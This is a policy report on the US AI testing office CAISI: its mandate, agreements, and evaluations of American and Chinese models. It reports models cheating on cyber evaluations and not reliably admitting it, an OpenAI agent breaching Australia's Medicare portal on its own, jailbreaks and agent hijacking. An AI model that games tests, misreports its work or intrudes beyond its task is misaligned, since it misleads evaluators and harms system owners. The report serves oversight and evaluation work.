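# CAISI's mandate to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that pose national-security risks

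## What CAISI was told to do, and where the instruction came from

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small US government office that tests AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST writes guidance and helps industry agree on voluntary standards, but it does not license AI models or order them off the market. President Biden's administration set up the office in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. On 3 June 2025, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI and gave it a list of tasks, including leading unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. It became CAISSI in autumn 2026.

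An evaluation is a test of an AI model. The office's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, says the purpose of evaluations is to "assess and compare how AI models perform on different tasks". A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. For example, testers might give a model software with a known security flaw and see whether it finds the flaw and writes code to exploit it. Other tests are needed to find out how often real customers try this and whether the developer's filters would stop them.

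"Unclassified" means that the test uses no secret government information. Company engineers, university biologists and foreign partners can therefore take part without a security clearance, and CAISI can in principle publish what it finds, though a developer's trade secrets or a working recipe for harm may still stay private. Testers cannot use secret intelligence about how hostile states break into networks, or "restricted data", the legal category that covers the design of nuclear weapons. They can test whether a model answers hard questions about published virology, but they cannot check its advice against what a weapons laboratory's scientists know.

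### The June 2025 statement

Lutnick gave the instruction in a press release, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained in it that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The office would stay within NIST and act as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. Its six tasks, in short:

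1. Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead the unclassified national-security evaluations.
3. Assess the capabilities of US and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.
4. Look for security holes and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to take control).
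5. Coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on test methods and on the tests themselves.
6. Represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology, and work for US dominance of international AI standards.

CAISI's second task, the mandate itself, is to establish the agreements and "lead unclassified evaluations" of those AI capabilities that "may pose risks to national security". In this work, CAISI "will focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons."

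A voluntary agreement is a contract under which a developer gives CAISI access to its models. The developer can refuse to sign, and the statement sets no penalty for refusing. Lutnick also named evaluators, the outside organisations that test models, as possible partners, so CAISI can use their testing methods.

Lutnick runs the Commerce Department and has no authority over the Pentagon or the Energy Department, so CAISI could "lead" other agencies only as far as they were willing to cooperate. The fifth task fits this reading because it uses the word "coordinate".

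The two sentences set slightly different standards for risk. "May pose risks" is broad and covers any capability that could plausibly cause harm, whether or not anyone has shown that it does. "Demonstrable" is narrower, but the statement does not define it. It could mean a risk that a test can reveal or one that somebody has already demonstrated, and which meaning applies was later disputed. Two other terms loosen the limit. "Focus" sets a priority, which leaves room for other work, and "such as" makes the three fields examples rather than a closed list.

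### What NSM-25 had already assigned

Much of this wording had appeared seven months earlier in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Biden signed on 24 October 2024. Section 3.3 covered the testing of AI models and made AISI responsible for the unclassified part. The two texts compare as follows.

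| | NSM-25, section 3.3 | June 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Role towards industry | Primary government point of contact with AI developers | Industry's primary point of contact in the government |
| Basis | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements |
| Timing | Before and after release; AISI leads the tests before release | No timing |
| Object | Frontier AI models (the most advanced ones) | AI capabilities |
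| Named risks | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy, "other risks as appropriate" | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, after "such as" |
| Nuclear risk | Excluded; the Energy Department leads | No mention |
| Civil rights, privacy, bias | Included "as appropriate" | No mention |
| Reports | At least one a year to the President | No mention |

Lutnick's three examples are the first three items on Biden's list, in the same order, but he left out the fourth, system autonomy. A few paragraphs after that list, Biden told AISI to test whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether they could automate the building of other models with dangerous abilities. Those tests concern what a system might do without a person directing it, while the three remaining examples mostly concern people who misuse a system. Lutnick introduced his examples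 with "such as", so CAISI can still test for autonomy, but the June 2025 statement contains no instruction to do so.

Lutnick's text also doesn't specify when CAISI should test models, an omission that is less conspicuous but perhaps matters as much. NSM-25 directed AISI to build a lasting capacity to test models before public release and, within 180 days, to seek such tests of at least two frontier models. Testing before release gives the developer a chance to fix problems first, while testing afterwards mostly informs the government about models that are already public. Lutnick's text allows both, and which one CAISI performs depends on what each developer agrees to.

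The loss of the civil-rights clause is easier to explain. The White House had included discrimination, bias and freedom of expression among the subjects of voluntary testing in 2024, and Lutnick appears to have had this kind of work in mind when he remarked on censorship. The third and fourth tasks he set, on adversaries' systems, have no counterpart in section 3.3.

Lutnick did not mention NSM-25, and a cabinet secretary cannot cancel a presidential memorandum. By then Trump had rescinded Executive Order 14110, the Biden order that called for the memorandum. The comparison therefore shows which parts of AISI's old job the new leadership chose to restate, but does not by itself settle the legal standing of the rest.

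### Who did the secret testing

In NSM-25, Biden also assigned classified testing to other agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, was given classified cyber testing. Its AI Security Center had 120 days to develop rapid, systematic tests of whether a model could detect, generate or worsen offensive cyber threats. The Energy Department, which looks after the nuclear arsenal through its National Nuclear Security Administration, also had 120 days to begin building tests for nuclear and radiological risks. Those tests could be classified or unclassified. Energy was to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after modifications that might bring out more ability.

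AISI led the unclassified tests for chemical and biological risks. No agency was the obvious choice to lead the classified ones, so AISI and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security had 210 days to draw up a roadmap together, and Energy had 270 days to set up a pilot project with suitable facilities. The roadmap was also meant to address how to keep such tests from looking like a weapons programme to outsiders.

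The White House connected the two halves through AISI. Any agency that tested an AI system for safety was to share its results with AISI within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, AISI would tell the developer. An agency that wanted to use a model for the government's own national-security work had to judge for itself whether the model was fit for that use, which was outside AISI's remit.

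The June 2025 statement includes none of these mechanisms. It uses the word "coordinate" and lists departments. The word "unclassified" implies that somebody else does the classified evaluations, but the statement does not name who. Trump returned to that question a year later in Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) dates to 2 June 2026. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the order has the NSA judge models against a secret benchmark.

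### The agreements and the taskforce

In August 2024, AISI signed formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to EA Crux Project. It also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart. Biden's presidential memorandum NSM-25, issued in October 2024, therefore gave government-wide standing to voluntary testing that two companies had already accepted. When Lutnick told CAISI in June 2025 to "establish voluntary agreements", the office could use AISI's agreements as a model.

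The links to other agencies were older than the new name too. On 20 November 2024, less than a month after NSM-25, AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with itself in the chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA;
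- the Energy Department, with ten of the national laboratories it runs;
- the Homeland Security Department, with its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect civilian networks;
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

The members were to lend expertise and equipment, develop test methods together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They covered a much wider range of subjects than AISI did. Besides cyber, chemical and biological risks, NIST named nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. AISI, a civilian office, could not lead tests of AI for nuclear risks, but it could chair the group that included the people who did.

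The taskforce continued after the change of government, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, with CAISI in AISI's place. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which MacKenzie published for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in the week of the announcement, described CAISI as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The taskforce is the best evidence for that reading, which seems right for the cyber, biological and chemical work but is harder to reconcile with the disappearance of autonomy from the list.

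### What the AI Action Plan added

Trump ordered an AI strategy in an executive order of 23 January 2025, and officials received more than 10,000 public comments while writing it, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*. The resulting AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, gave CAISI's testing role White House backing seven weeks after Lutnick's statement. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has a plain-text copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), with the relevant chapters near the end.

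The chapter on frontier models opens with a warning that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". It then gives a strategic reason for testing American models in particular. Because the United States leads in AI, what its best models can do now shows what adversaries will soon have. By this reasoning, testing is useful even to an official who fully trusts American companies.

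Four recommendations follow. CAISI should lead the evaluation of frontier systems for national-security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that know about cyber and "CBRNE" risks. It should also lead assessments of adversaries' AI systems, a task similar to Lutnick's third and fourth. Federal agencies, including NIST, CAISI, the Energy and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies, should prioritize hiring leading AI researchers. Finally, CAISI should build national-security evaluations with security agencies and research institutions, and keep them up to date. The biosecurity chapter repeats this last recommendation word for word, after two proposals about screening the customers of companies that make synthetic DNA.

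CBRNE stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, so the plan covers radiological, nuclear and explosive risks that Lutnick had not named. The chapter does not use the words "demonstrable" or "unclassified", and its phrase "in the near future" leaves room for tests of abilities that models do not yet have. The plan does not restore system autonomy as a subject for evaluation. The nearest thing is in another chapter, where CAISI is to help DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with a programme on interpretability (working out why a model gives the answers it gives) and on controlling AI systems. The stated reason is that the military cannot rely on systems whose behaviour it cannot predict.

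The frontier chapter contains no instruction to publish results. Under a narrow instruction in an earlier chapter, CAISI should, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points.

### How binding the instructions are

None of these documents is an act of Congress, and their force differs. The June 2025 statement binds CAISI's staff in practice, because a secretary can tell a unit of the department what to work on. It imposes no duty on companies or other departments, and Lutnick or a successor could replace it with another press release. Its opening announces only "plans to reform" the institute.

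A presidential memorandum such as NSM-25 goes further because a president can direct all executive agencies at once, which is how Biden could set deadlines for the NSA. But he could not force a private developer to cooperate, and he made AISI's tests of two models "subject to private sector cooperation".

The AI Action Plan has political weight across the government because it comes from the White House, but it is a strategy document, and its items on CAISI are listed under "Recommended Policy Actions". An agency that ignored them would risk the President's displeasure but break no law. NIST uses stronger wording in its list of CAISI news, where it writes that Trump "tasked" CAISI through the plan with working with leading developers. Under either wording, CAISI needs a developer's consent to test a model, unless anyone can download it.

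### From AI to SI

The latest change came on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order "to replace the term 'Artificial Intelligence'", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) put it. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that letters, websites, reports and policy documents had to switch to "super intelligence" or "SI", while old rules, contracts and grants were exempt. The order applies to the executive branch as far as the law permits. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, it keeps the existing statutory definition of AI for the new term. The President's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress.

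NIST moved quickly. Its general page on AI, now NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), was last edited on 30 September, the day after the signing. The testing office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, a name in use by 12 October, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The change also rearranged the title, since replacing only "AI" would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, still introduced the office by what it had been called "until recently".

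The six tasks on NIST's page for the centre have hardly changed. "SI" has replaced "AI", and the first and last tasks now refer to "NIST staff" instead of the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. The evaluation mandate differs only in the abbreviation. CAISI must still lead unclassified evaluations, now of "SI capabilities", and focus on demonstrable risks, with the same three examples.

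## What CAISI has tested and what it has published

### How an evaluation runs

CAISI usually begins an evaluation of an American model by making a voluntary agreement with the developer. It said in May 2026 that developers frequently supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and refusals would keep CAISI from measuring what the model can do. CAISI needs no agreement to evaluate a model with open weights, because anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model. It runs these models on its own cloud servers.

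Separate teams handle the risks that Lutnick named. According to the careers page of the office, now listed as CAISSI, the Cyber team tests whether models can find software flaws, write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and automate other attack tasks. The Chem/Bio team tests models on computational chemistry and biology, including designing biological molecules. A third team, Frontier Assessment, works with developers on pre-release tests and writes briefings for officials.

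In many tests the model works as an agent, which means that it takes a series of steps with software tools. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American institute and its British counterpart, set out the routine in their technical report on OpenAI's o1:

1. The testing software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far.
2. The model replies with a command.
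3. The software runs the command in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and sends back the result.

The loop continues until the model solves the task or reaches its step limit. Staff first try the setup on practice tasks and fix any problems that hold the model back for reasons unrelated to its ability. With o1, some problems remained after this stage, so staff made more fixes and reran the full set of tasks.

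Other agencies can join CAISI's evaluations, mostly through the TRAINS Taskforce. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of o1's cyber tests and commented on how realistic the tasks were. CAISI's newest agreements also allow testing in classified settings, although its mandate covers only unclassified work.

The developer then receives the findings and decides what to change, and the public may or may not hear anything. In both 2024 tests described below, the developer received the findings before releasing the model.

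### The 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

US AISI and UK AISI jointly published two sets of results in late 2024. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* came out on 19 November, and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* followed a month later. The institutes tested both models on cyber skills, biology, and software and AI development. They also tested Claude's safeguards.

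For the cyber tests, AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately flawed system or solves a puzzle to find a hidden string of text. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once. Claude solved 32.5% of the challenges and o1 solved 45%. In each case, the best of the older models that AISI ran for comparison solved 35%. o1 solved every challenge that the other models solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did.

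That is 18 challenges against 14, and with so few tasks the standard error was about eight percentage points for each model. The gap might be quite different on another set of challenges. A comparison with people was more informative about the models' skill at the time. None of them solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

The biology tests used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) on practical laboratory research. Claude did much worse than human experts on questions about cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. It matched them on reading tables and slightly beat them on DNA and protein sequences when it had software to handle the sequences. For o1, AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally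 fell, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had inflated the models' scores.

These questions do not directly concern biological weapons. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote in their technical report on Claude that they tested only practical research tasks and left out weapons knowledge. UK AISI ran its own biology tests but did not publish the findings.

In the software tests, each model had to improve a machine-learning system. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% matched the best human result. Claude averaged 57% and o1 48%. Of the published tests, these come closest to covering system autonomy, a subject Lutnick later left off his list. AISI tested Claude's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Publicly available jailbreaks worked in most cases.

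The institutes acknowledged the tests' limits. They had little time, spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, and tested an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools. More capable agent software might have raised the scores. The British cyber tasks included only two at expert level and none at the level of state hackers, which are presumably the cases that matter most to national security. Both technical reports warn against treating the results as evidence that a model is safe to release.

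### Work with American developers since June 2025

The first detailed account of CAISI's work with American companies under its new name was OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published in September 2025. It describes two previously unknown security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

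This is good evidence that CAISI's staff have technical skill and that developers act on what they find. But CAISI tested a product's security, which belongs more to the first of Lutnick's six tasks than to the mandate. On capabilities, OpenAI gave no scores and wrote only that it had worked with CAISI for over a year on evaluations in cyber, "chemical-biological" and other areas relevant to national security.

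The same day, Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that both institutes had received access to its systems at various stages of development. CAISI (2025) followed with a few paragraphs that refer readers to the companies' posts for details.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering joint research and the testing of models before and after release. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, which date from 2024, were continuing under updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). CAISI therefore had arrangements with five leading American developers.

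In the same announcement, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. It did not name the models or say how many tests took place before release, so the total is hard to interpret. One evaluation could be a month of work by several agencies or a quick run through a standard set of tasks. By then CAISI and its predecessor had published only a handful of reports on named models.

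Developers have since confirmed the testing in general terms. Anthropic lists CAISI among its external evaluators, and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the American and British institutes with "concrete improvements" to the company's systems. Neither statement identifies the dangerous abilities CAISI looked for. When CAISI announced the May agreements, Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote that it would have to explain publicly what its tests look for, not just name its partners, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

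### The assessments of Chinese models

CAISI has published much more about Chinese models. Each of its four assessments from September 2025 to July 2026 compares a Chinese developer's work with American models.

| Chinese model | Published | American models compared | A cyber result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
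| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 12 December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 40% on Cybench; GPT-5 scored 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond; GPT-5.5 scored 71% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 17 July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 39% on CTF-Archive-Diamond; GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% |

CTF-Archive-Diamond is CAISI's own set of 285 hard capture-the-flag challenges. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4's score on it from a sample of the tasks.

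In its first and broadest assessment, CAISI ran 19 benchmarks and found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American models on performance, cost and security. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with (agent hijacking). Lutnick used the release to declare that "American AI dominates".

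CAISI also published later findings that were less favorable to American models. In September 2025, it found an American model that cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. GLM-5.2 withstood all 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried. These later results are evidence against the suspicion that the assessments exist only to make Chinese models look bad.

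CAISI's most quoted kind of result is the lag, the number of months by which a Chinese model trails the best American ones. To calculate it, CAISI borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

*p* = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the test results and converts them to a points scale, on which DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A gap of that size means that on a task where DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance. DeepSeek V4's overall performance was close to that of GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier, and so CAISI put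 the lag at eight months.

DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI has the better case, because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two whose tasks were not public. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. On PortBench, a non-public benchmark that tests how well a model can rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap was smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, where they scored 90% and 96%.

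Still, the lag depends on what goes into the average. CAISI gave cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equal weight, so the combined score is a poor measure of any one danger. CAISI also calculated GLM-5.2's cyber ability separately and found it level with that of Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2, while its overall ability matched that of a model about six months older.

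Only part of this work falls under the mandate. In the DeepSeek assessment, CAISI cited the AI Action Plan's instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models and Lutnick's separate instructions to assess adversaries' AI systems and the adoption of foreign AI. The cyber scores serve both the mandate and these other instructions. The other instructions are also why CAISI counted downloads and measured how often models repeat Communist Party talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, agreed with about 26% of such points in Chinese and 7% in English.

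### What one score measures

The hardest cyber test in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Opus 4.8 38.1%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2%.

The benchmark contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that later fixed it. The model then has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can. The scoring software checks for 16 signs of progress, called flags, ranging from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the share of available flags the model captures across all the flaws.

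If all 16 flags were available for every flaw, GLM-5.2 captured an average of 3.4 per flaw and Mythos Preview 9.2. The average does not show how the flags were spread, which would matter a great deal to a defender. GLM-5.2 could have made a little progress on most flaws, or written complete exploits for nine and failed at the rest.

The score also doesn't measure how well a model finds unknown flaws, because the patch shows where to look. It doesn't cover the rest of an attack either, such as choosing a target, getting into its network and avoiding detection. V8 is one piece of software, and a model that is good at attacking it may be worse at attacking others. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, for instance, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview. The V8 test also had no human participants, so it cannot measure how much the model would help a criminal.

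CAISI first tested what the models could do, then separately tested the safeguards that limit what users can get from them. For the capability tests, it used versions of the American models without the outside filters that public versions have, though the refusals trained into the models stayed active. In the safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which are not openly malicious. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its refusals, so CAISI treats the safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

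### How cheating distorts scores

A score can also mislead if the model found a way around the task. CAISI searched its old test records for this, and Hamin and Edelman describe the results in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. In some cases a model had looked up the answer online. In others it had satisfied the automatic grader without doing the work, for example by crashing a server with a flood of data when the task was to exploit a particular flaw.

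Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. It accounted for 0.3% of test runs on Cybench but 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. These are minimum figures because, as CAISI acknowledged, the AI tool it used to find suspicious runs could have missed some. People then checked the successes. CAISI also found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones.

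Cheating raises a model's score without any gain in the skill the test is meant to measure. NIST's *Background* to the findings points out that it also makes comparisons unfair, because a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions is at a disadvantage against one that does not. Small differences in score are the most easily distorted. In the Kimi assessment, Opus 4 scored 66.7% on CVE-Bench and GPT-5 scored 65.6%, and Opus 4 was one of the models that CAISI had caught bypassing the intended flaws on that benchmark. Cheating on a few per cent of runs could account for a lead of that size, though not for GPT-5's lead of more than 30 points over Kimi on Cybench.

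Newer models still try to cheat. In July 2026, CyberScoop reported that every model the British institute had checked for cheating on cyber tests, including Mythos Preview, had attempted it. The models did not reliably admit it when asked. Evaluators can block internet access, write clearer rules and read the transcripts, but each fix takes time, and they have little of it when a developer is waiting to release a model.

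### What is public for each risk

The published record is uneven across the three risks that Lutnick named.

| Risk | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Full results for two models in 2024; later scores as comparisons in reports on Chinese models | Capability scores in all four assessments, and tests of safeguards |
| Biosecurity | Laboratory-research questions in 2024; willingness to answer sensitive questions in 2026 | Willingness to answer sensitive questions, for GLM-5.2 |
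| Chemical weapons | No separate score | No separate score |

Cybersecurity testing is far ahead of testing in other areas, partly because a computer can check whether an exploit works and many of the tasks are already public. In biology, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than American models and less often than other Chinese ones. But the benchmark measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, not whether the answer is correct, so a model that gave long, useless instructions would look as dangerous as one that gave accurate ones.

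The only evidence that CAISI has tested for chemical-weapons risks is indirect, namely OpenAI's remark about "chemical-biological" evaluations and the existence of the Chem/Bio team. General science benchmarks include chemistry questions, but a good score on those shows little about weapons. CAISI may well have done more testing than it has published, since a detailed account could help someone make a weapon. The British institute kept even its 2024 biology results private.

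CAISI publishes more about Chinese models than American ones because it can download the Chinese models and has been instructed to publish some findings about them, while its work on American models depends on the developers' cooperation. Since 2024, most of its published scores for American models have appeared as points of comparison for Chinese ones. The GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, disclosed CAISI's scores for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had decided not to make generally available.

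## Whether the scope, powers and resources are enough

People who want CAISI to do more disagree about whether it is limited by the tasks Lutnick chose, its lack of legal power, or its budget of about $10 million a year. Others think it should stay small and voluntary and focus on a short list of dangers.

### The case for a narrow scope

Lutnick's main argument was that a short list of technical dangers gives officials less room to pass off censorship and regulation as national security. If CAISI reports that a model wrote a working exploit, the developer can rerun the test and dispute the result, whereas a dispute over whether a model was bad for society would be about values, and the next administration could change the definition of "bad."

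A narrow scope may also keep developers willing to submit models for testing. A company can more easily justify to its lawyers handing over a model without safeguards if the testers are looking for exploits rather than checking it for political bias. The evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI still submitted o1 for testing after Biden had put autonomy and civil rights on AISI's list. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements under the narrower mandate, but nobody has shown that the wider one had kept them away.

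### What critics think is missing

A month after the renaming, Carvao (2025) wrote that it marked a turn away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" and toward "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

The risk critics name most often is loss of control, in which an AI system does something harmful that nobody asked for and people cannot easily stop it. Lutnick left this risk out when he dropped system autonomy from Biden's list. By autumn 2026, the worry had spread well beyond specialists. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), joined consumer and AI safety groups in a 16 September letter to Senate leaders that cited incidents of models "escaping human oversight and even committing cybersecurity crimes".

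The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, proposed a larger office called "CAISI+" in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The office's tests would cover "adversarial behavior or goals (such as deception or power-seeking)" as well as dangerous capabilities.

Critics also regret that the mandate dropped wider public concerns such as discrimination, but this is a weaker reason to change it. Someone can take such harms seriously without wanting the people who test exploits to measure them. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework for AI law in October. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), it deals with children's use of AI and with "consequential decisions" separately from the testing of frontier models.

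### What counts as a demonstrable risk

Lutnick's undefined phrase "demonstrable risks" has two possible readings: dangerous capabilities that a test can show, or harms that somebody has already suffered.

Lutnick's examples fit the first reading better. Biosecurity would have been an odd choice if he had meant harms already seen, because in mid-2025 much of the case for worrying about AI and biological weapons came from tests. FAS, for instance, cites evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that could not rule out the model advising a novice on making a bioweapon. But failing to rule out a risk does little to demonstrate it. Lutnick's phrase therefore has to cover risks that a test might reveal as well as those that a test has revealed, because otherwise CAISI would need a test's result before it could justify running the test.

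Requiring a past harm stops officials from acting on speculation. But that requirement makes more sense for a regulator deciding whether to restrict a product than for a testing office, which has to give warning before anyone is hurt to be useful.

A 2026 case shows how much CAISI's scope depends on how its mandate is read. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The harm was a cyber intrusion, which falls under the first field on Lutnick's list, but no malicious user was behind it.

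If "demonstrable" means a harm already seen, the breach qualifies, because it happened to a real government. It also seems relevant to American national security, even though its effects on an Australian health portal were minor, because an agent that breaks into one government's system when nobody wanted it to might do the same to another's.

If "demonstrable" means that a test can show the capability, the Medicare breach qualifies only in part. CAISI's cyber tests can show that a model is able to break into a system, but not whether it will do so when its user wanted something else, because CAISI tells the model to attack in these tests. Researchers call this tendency a propensity, and two models with the same score on a hacking benchmark could differ widely in it. The Medicare case may therefore fit the mandate's word "capabilities" less well than it fits "demonstrable".

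CAISI could also test propensities. For example, it could give an agent an ordinary office task, place a poorly protected system within reach, forbid the agent to enter it, and count how often the agent does so anyway. CAISI has done related work, searching old test records for cheating. Rare behaviour is difficult to detect this way. If an agent broke in once in every 10,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 runs would miss this about 90% of the time, but a company that ran a million tasks could expect about 100 break-ins.

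A test shortly before public release is too late to catch early problems if the developer's staff have been using the model for months. ARI and the other signatories complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents "with unreleased models". The groups therefore asked for independent evaluation of AI development as well as of finished models, which is a much bigger request than adding a fourth field to Lutnick's list.

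### What CAISI cannot do

CAISI cannot make a developer hand over a model. It cannot delay a release, attach conditions to one, or order a fix if it finds something alarming. It also cannot demand a company's records after an incident.

CAISI can ask companies to cooperate, and this has worked better than one might expect. Five leading American developers have agreed to give it access, and OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Supporters of the voluntary system can fairly argue that a willing company gives more help than a reluctant one would under a court order, including engineers who help the testers get the best performance from a model.

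Some Republicans see little need for government direction at all. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," House Speaker Mike Johnson said of AI companies in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Johnson warned that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium on AI development. Senator Thom Tillis wanted the industry to write its own rules first and said Congress could then "codify some of them". Neither was speaking about CAISI, but a voluntary testing office fits both positions.

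ARI and its allies replied that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Five signed agreements do not show that CAISI saw every important model, or saw it early enough to matter. A developer could sign and still withhold its strongest internal system, or allow three days of testing when three weeks were needed. It would also have the most reason to refuse testing when it expected the worst results.

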